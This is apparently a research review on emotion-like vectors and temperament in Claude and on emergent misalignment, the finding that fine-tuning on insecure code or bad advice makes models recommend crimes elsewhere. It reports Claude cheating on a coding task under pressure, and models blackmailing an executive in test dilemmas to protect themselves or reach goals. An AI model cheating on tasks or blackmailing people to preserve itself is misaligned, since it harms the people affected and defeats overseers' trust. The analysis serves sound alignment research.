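### Whether Claude can be calm by temperament

A calm temperament doesn't require a lasting feeling of calm. Calm people are not conscious of being calm all day, and what distinguishes them is how they react when something goes wrong. As a simple model, suppose that the reading on the "calm" vector just before a reply is

$$c = b - k\,p$$

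where $p$ is how provoking the situation is, $b$ is the reading when nothing is wrong, and $k$ is how quickly calm gives way. Take two models that both have $b$ = 2, one with $k$ = 0.5 and the other with $k$ = 2. In a peaceful conversation both read 2. After a mild insult ($p$ = 1) they read 1.5 and 0, and after a serious threat ($p$ = 3) they read 0.5 and −4. The model with the lower $k$ has the calmer temperament, but neither $b$ nor $k$ is an activation. Both are consequences of the network's weights, which stay fixed throughout the conversation. The failed search therefore counts (as far as a failed search can) against a lasting mood in Claude, and hardly at all against a temperament.

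Some evidence suggests that Claude's emotional reactions have stable tendencies. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After this training, vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" were more active just before its replies, and vectors such as "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. This resembles a move towards low-key gloom more than towards serenity. The changes on neutral questions closely matched those on emotionally difficult ones (r = 0.90), as one would expect if training had altered a temperament.

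In the simple model, this is mostly evidence about $b$. Calmness under pressure depends on $k$, and the evidence about $k$ from the coding tasks is less reassuring. In one transcript, the "desperate" vector became more active with each failed attempt, until Claude found a way to cheat. Measuring the vectors at several levels of pressure, across many kinds of task, would show whether Claude is even-tempered in general or only when things are going well.

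### Network, conversation or persona

It is also unclear what would have the temperament. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the closely related question of what, if anything, counts as a mind when people talk to a language model. One candidate is the network with its fixed weights, which takes part in a huge number of conversations at once. Another is the *virtual instance*, the network as it runs through a single conversation, regardless of which computers it runs on. They also consider the persona, a stable profile of dispositions that can return in other conversations.

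The usual objection to attributing traits to the network is that it behaves too differently in different contexts. A network that plays both a patient teacher and a raging king is not calm or angry overall, though it is disposed to be calm when it plays the teacher. But some tendencies may survive a change of character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder latents that produce the assistant's typical traits. One of them, which makes the model validate users' emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers compared. Sympathy of that kind might belong to the network, or at least to every character it plays in conversation. *The Assistant in Disguise* reports that characters in the model's stories lack the features that role-played personas share with the assistant.

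Other traits seem to depend on the persona. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about two types of character, for example helpful and dismissive ones, who responded to the same trigger in different ways. The default assistant mostly picked up the habits of characters that resembled it, such as helpful and polite ones. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters influenced it more. The same trained weights therefore produced different habits depending on the persona.

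A trait has to last, so a single conversation is better described as having moods than traits. One can also say that a conversation continues when the calm assistant in it is replaced by a different character. Similarly, the railway worker Phineas Gage became impulsive and difficult after an iron rod passed through his brain, but people generally regard him as the same man with a changed personality.

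If calmness belongs to the persona, it can last across conversations, because the same persona returns in each new one. Beckmann and Butlin consider the lack of memory between those conversations a significant disadvantage of this view. That lack matters a good deal to whether the conversations involve one mind, but less to whether there is a lasting temperament, which requires only that the same tendencies return.

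Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from *roles*, which are shallower and leave more of the underlying character in place. They cite work in which the assistant, playing the villain Voldemort, still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. This complicates the evidence that trait vectors differ between characters, because prompts created those characters, and they may be only roles. The pirate's separate vector for assertiveness may represent how the default assistant plays a loud pirate rather than how a pirate persona asserts itself. One test would be to have the user drop the game and ask for help with a tax return, then check whether the model disagrees about deductions as the pirate or as the default assistant.

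## Emergent misalignment, where separately trained models come to share a direction

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, a chat model on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rates depend heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% on a broader set of 48. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports.

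In emergent misalignment, training a model on one subject changes its behaviour on many others, as if the training had changed a single variable. Retraining one habit in the three-habit model does not have this broad effect. If any trait of a language model has a unified realizer, emergent misalignment is a good place to look for it.

### Two ways to remove a direction

Soligo and colleagues looked for a shared direction in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). As Nadaf recounts, they fine-tuned copies of one model on different harmful datasets and found a direction for each copy by difference in means. The directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 at all but four layers. Removing one copy's direction from other copies eliminated 90% of the misaligned answers in one case and 78% in another.

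All the copies started from the same weights, so the result shows that training on different data can give one model similar directions, but not that different models would develop them. The directions could also be similar simply because models that recommend crimes in much the same words will have similar activations while they do so, whatever made them misbehave. The removal experiments are better evidence, because they test whether the behaviour depends on the direction.

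Removing the direction at every layer cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Fine-tuning had trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. Removing the direction only from what the adapter added to the activations cut the rate to 13%.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose activations have two entries and the shared direction is (1, 0). At one layer, the adapter adds (0.4, 10), which is almost at right angles to that direction, with a cosine of 0.04. A later layer of the original model adds half of the second entry to the first, bringing the first entry to 0.4 + 5 = 5.4. Removing the direction from only the adapter's output leaves (0, 10), so the first entry still reaches 5. Removing the direction at every layer keeps the first entry at zero.

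Ablation at every layer therefore tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction, whatever the source of the activity along it, while editing the adapter's output measures how much the fine-tuning itself writes along that direction. The cosine of 0.04 in the example is the value Soligo and colleagues measured between the shared direction and an adapter's output. It is small, but nearly three times the typical value between random directions in that model. So the fine-tuning seems to act mostly through mechanisms that were already in the model, and the shared direction looks more like a common control point than a record of what the training changed.

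### A structure that existed before the training

If the mechanism was already there, researchers should be able to find it in a model that has not been made misaligned. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5 14B, running the model on the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer's wording was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a four-dimensional *subspace* (all the combinations of four directions) for each of four domains, including sports and code.

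Nadaf's test is close to a search for the single variable in the imaginary cautious model, and it found considerable overlap between domains. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, subspaces for different domains scored 0.51 on average, while random subspaces scored 0.0008. Some overlap is unsurprising, since Nadaf used the same kind of prompt in every domain, and subspaces for writing style overlapped even more (0.80). But the part of the reckless–cautious contrast that the domains shared overlapped by only 0.18 with the shared part of the style contrast, so what the domains share isn't mainly tone.

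Nadaf then intervened on this subspace in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Stop the weights from changing along it during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% without the restriction |
| Add it to the original model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% | none with a random vector |
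| Remove it from the activations of a finished misaligned model | 36% fewer | no reduction with a random subspace |

Nadaf fixed the subspace before the fine-tuning, so it can't be a by-product of it. Adding the subspace was enough to make a normal model misbehave, with at least 98% of its answers still coherent. Restricting the weights had no effect, which is consistent with an adapter that writes in one place and produces its effect in another.

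The prevention result is hard to interpret because removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in the domain it was trained on. Its score for following the narrow lesson fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf can't rule out that the intervention left the model unable to represent any bad character. If so, the experiment shows that narrow and broad misbehaviour need some of the same mechanisms, but not that those mechanisms spread a lesson from one subject to another. The last row of the table also suggests that a model that is already misaligned can misbehave without the subspace. All these results come from one model that had already been trained as an assistant, so it is not known whether the subspace comes from that training or from pretraining.

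### The same attention heads

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* looked for shared components rather than shared directions. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original's activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same for all three models.

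If each list were a random draw of five heads, the expected number on all three lists would be

$$368 \times \left(\tfrac{5}{368}\right)^3 \approx 0.001$$

All the heads on the lists come from six neighbouring layers. Even if only the 96 heads in those layers could have qualified, the number expected by chance would be about 0.014, so the agreement is not luck. But the models also started from the same weights, and any of the fine-tunes would be likely to use heads that already carried information about what sort of speaker to imitate.

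The researchers next let each fine-tuned model write freely while replacing the outputs of its own top five heads with the original model's. For comparison, they did the same with random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
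| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, though a good part of the medical model's misalignment must come from elsewhere.

Two models can use the same head for different purposes, so the researchers also put the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. They compared the effect with that of the second model's own heads. A score of 0 means that the transferred outputs worked no better than the original model's, and 1 means that they worked as well as the second model's own. Average scores ranged from 0.59, for medical outputs in the financial model, to 1.19, for sports outputs in the medical model. The outputs of these heads in one fine-tuned model therefore work fairly well in another.

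However, the researchers measured the exchange's success narrowly. They checked the probability each model assigned to nine pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, all written earlier by the medical model. The models did not write any answers during the test, so it doesn't show that a financial model with medical heads would give harmful advice as often as before. It also doesn't show that the heads perform the same computation. The study covers only one architecture and one training run per dataset.

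### Where the agreement ends

The datasets in the circuit study all consist of questions followed by bad advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared advice with code. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04. Format seems to explain part of this difference. When they rewrote medical advice as code with the same content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the original.

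As with sycophantic and genuine agreement, a cosine near zero does not rule out a shared component. Both directions might include some harmfulness, with a much larger component for chatty advice in one direction and for computer code in the other. Insecure-code models do tend to put code where it doesn't belong. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found stray code or similar text in 37 to 66% of the answers from four such models, though most of the questions had nothing to do with coding.

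But another of Li and colleagues' results is difficult to explain this way. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. If the two directions shared a harmful component, removing the code direction should have lowered the rate at least slightly. A comparison with random directions would show whether this model simply gets worse when disturbed.

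There is no good evidence yet that different model families share the direction. Syed translated directions from one family's activation space into another's, and subtracting them often greatly reduced stray code, but random directions worked about as well. Syed also measured stray code rather than harmful content, so the experiment provides little evidence about misalignment in the usual sense.

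The misbehaviour also varies. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined versions of GPT-4o trained on bad advice in several subjects or on insecure code. One sparse autoencoder latent, which they named "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned version, and adding it to the original model led to misaligned answers. But they found ten latents that strongly affected misalignment, and their effects differed. The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a latent for sarcasm could cause factual errors. Different training data also activated different mixtures of the ten, and the mixture for insecure code was the most unusual. As with refusal, there seems to be a shared component, along with others that affect the form the behaviour takes.

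In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Among the many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Calling a model "misaligned" therefore gives a rough idea of how much its behaviour has changed, but is a poor guide to which behaviour to expect.

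Some models barely changed. The average shift was 0.57 in Ministral 3 14B, which also lost some of its general ability, and 0.001 in Qwen3.8 27B. The researchers suggest that their adapters may have had little effect on the Qwen model because they modified the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

### Good behaviour that did not spread

If a single variable controlled how responsible a model is, training it to behave well in one kind of situation should improve its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas show that this doesn't always happen. In these dilemmas, the model can protect itself or reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an executive. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant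 did the right thing. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%.

Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values worked much better, reducing the rate to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

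A much smaller dataset, in which *users* faced ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them thoughtful advice, generalised better. It matched the improvement on the test with about a tenth as much text as the first set of dilemmas, and the resulting model did best of those compared on overall misbehaviour in an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution (a document about how Claude should act and why), the rate on the test was 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of them were about blackmail.

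Kutasov and colleagues think that the advice teaches ethical reasoning and that the documents and stories change what the model expects an AI character to be like, but they acknowledge lacking a complete mechanistic explanation. Their evidence is about behaviour, so it can't show whether the successful training acted on a shared representation that the unsuccessful training missed.

Narrow good behaviour can spread in other circumstances. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it briefly on correct health advice. Its misalignment on unrelated questions almost vanished. This training only had to restore the character the model had until recently, which is presumably easier than giving it a better one.

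### Why some lessons might spread

Nadaf proposes an explanation that would cover both the harmful and the good cases. To predict text, a model needs some estimate of who is writing, because authors who are careless about one subject tend to be careless about others. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice gives the model evidence about the author, which changes its estimate and therefore its answers on every subject.

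The following numbers are invented. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% chance to a reckless author and 99% to a careful one. A reckless author would write a certain piece of bad advice with probability 0.5, and a careful one with probability 0.01. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a reckless author rise with each such example by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{example} \mid \text{reckless})}{P(\text{example} \mid \text{careful})} = \frac{0.5}{0.01} = 50$$

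After one example, the chance that the author is reckless is about 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the advice is labelled as teaching material, a careful author might well have written it too. The factor is then close to 1, so the estimate hardly changes.

The same reasoning could account for Anthropic's results. A principled character would refuse to blackmail the executive, but so would one that has merely learned to recognise this kind of test. Both fit the examples equally well, so no number of refusals would favour the principled character. But the principled character is much more likely to give someone in a different predicament a good explanation of why blackmail is wrong.

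On this account, a lesson needs a shared representation to spread, but the examples also have to change that representation. This is more plausible than the claim that whether a trait spreads depends only on whether it is unified, but the experimental support is mixed. Nadaf found that the first step of training on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the same code with an educational label did. After full training, however, the model's behaviour did not show the contrast that inspired the account. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 2 to 5% of cases, compared with 5 to 8% for those trained on the educational version.

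Li and colleagues argue instead that misbehaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured how far each test prompt lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer, both of which make the correlation look stronger. When they told the original models to be evil rather than fine-tuning them, the average correlation was near zero. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

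That is evidence against a persona that is fully on or fully off, but closeness to the training data and a shared persona could both contribute. If prompts that resemble the training data activate the reckless character more strongly, distance from that data will predict the harm even though one representation produces all of it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning partly predict which questions will get misaligned answers, typically accounting for 20 to 50% of the variation. They add that the training data must matter too, because the same question can get more misaligned answers after training on one dataset than on another.

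Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. *Position* (2026), which argues that this field needs stronger evidence, reports that a model fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences gave 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9%). These data contain nothing harmful to imitate, though unusual tastes might still suggest an unusual character. Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, misalignment barely increased.

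Some of the effect may also come from incidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained models alternately on harmful and harmless answers. At first, harmless training seemed to protect a model against becoming misaligned again, but the protection disappeared once the two kinds of answer were equally long. The models' representations also drifted back and forth during training, whether the models were becoming better or worse. This is a reason to doubt that a single direction simply grows as a model becomes misaligned, although the paper's evidence is correlational.

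The remaining explanation is that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than to be harmful only on the topic of their training, as Soligo and colleagues found in work that Zhang and colleagues cite. This explanation may be compatible with a shared representation, which could be why general harmfulness is easier to learn. If a network had to change many unrelated behaviors, like the fractured networks that Kumar and colleagues describe, narrow harmfulness would presumably be easier to learn.

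A shared representation is a good partial explanation of why training on bad advice about one subject leads to bad behaviour on others, at least in the Qwen2.5 models where researchers have tested it most closely. The explanation is much less certain for insecure code and untested for good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues' models would allow a direct test. Researchers could find a reckless–cautious subspace in the original Claude model, then check whether training on advice about dilemmas moved the model along it while training on thousands of correct refusals did not. If both kinds of training moved the model equally far, something other than the shared representation would have to explain why the effects of only one spread.
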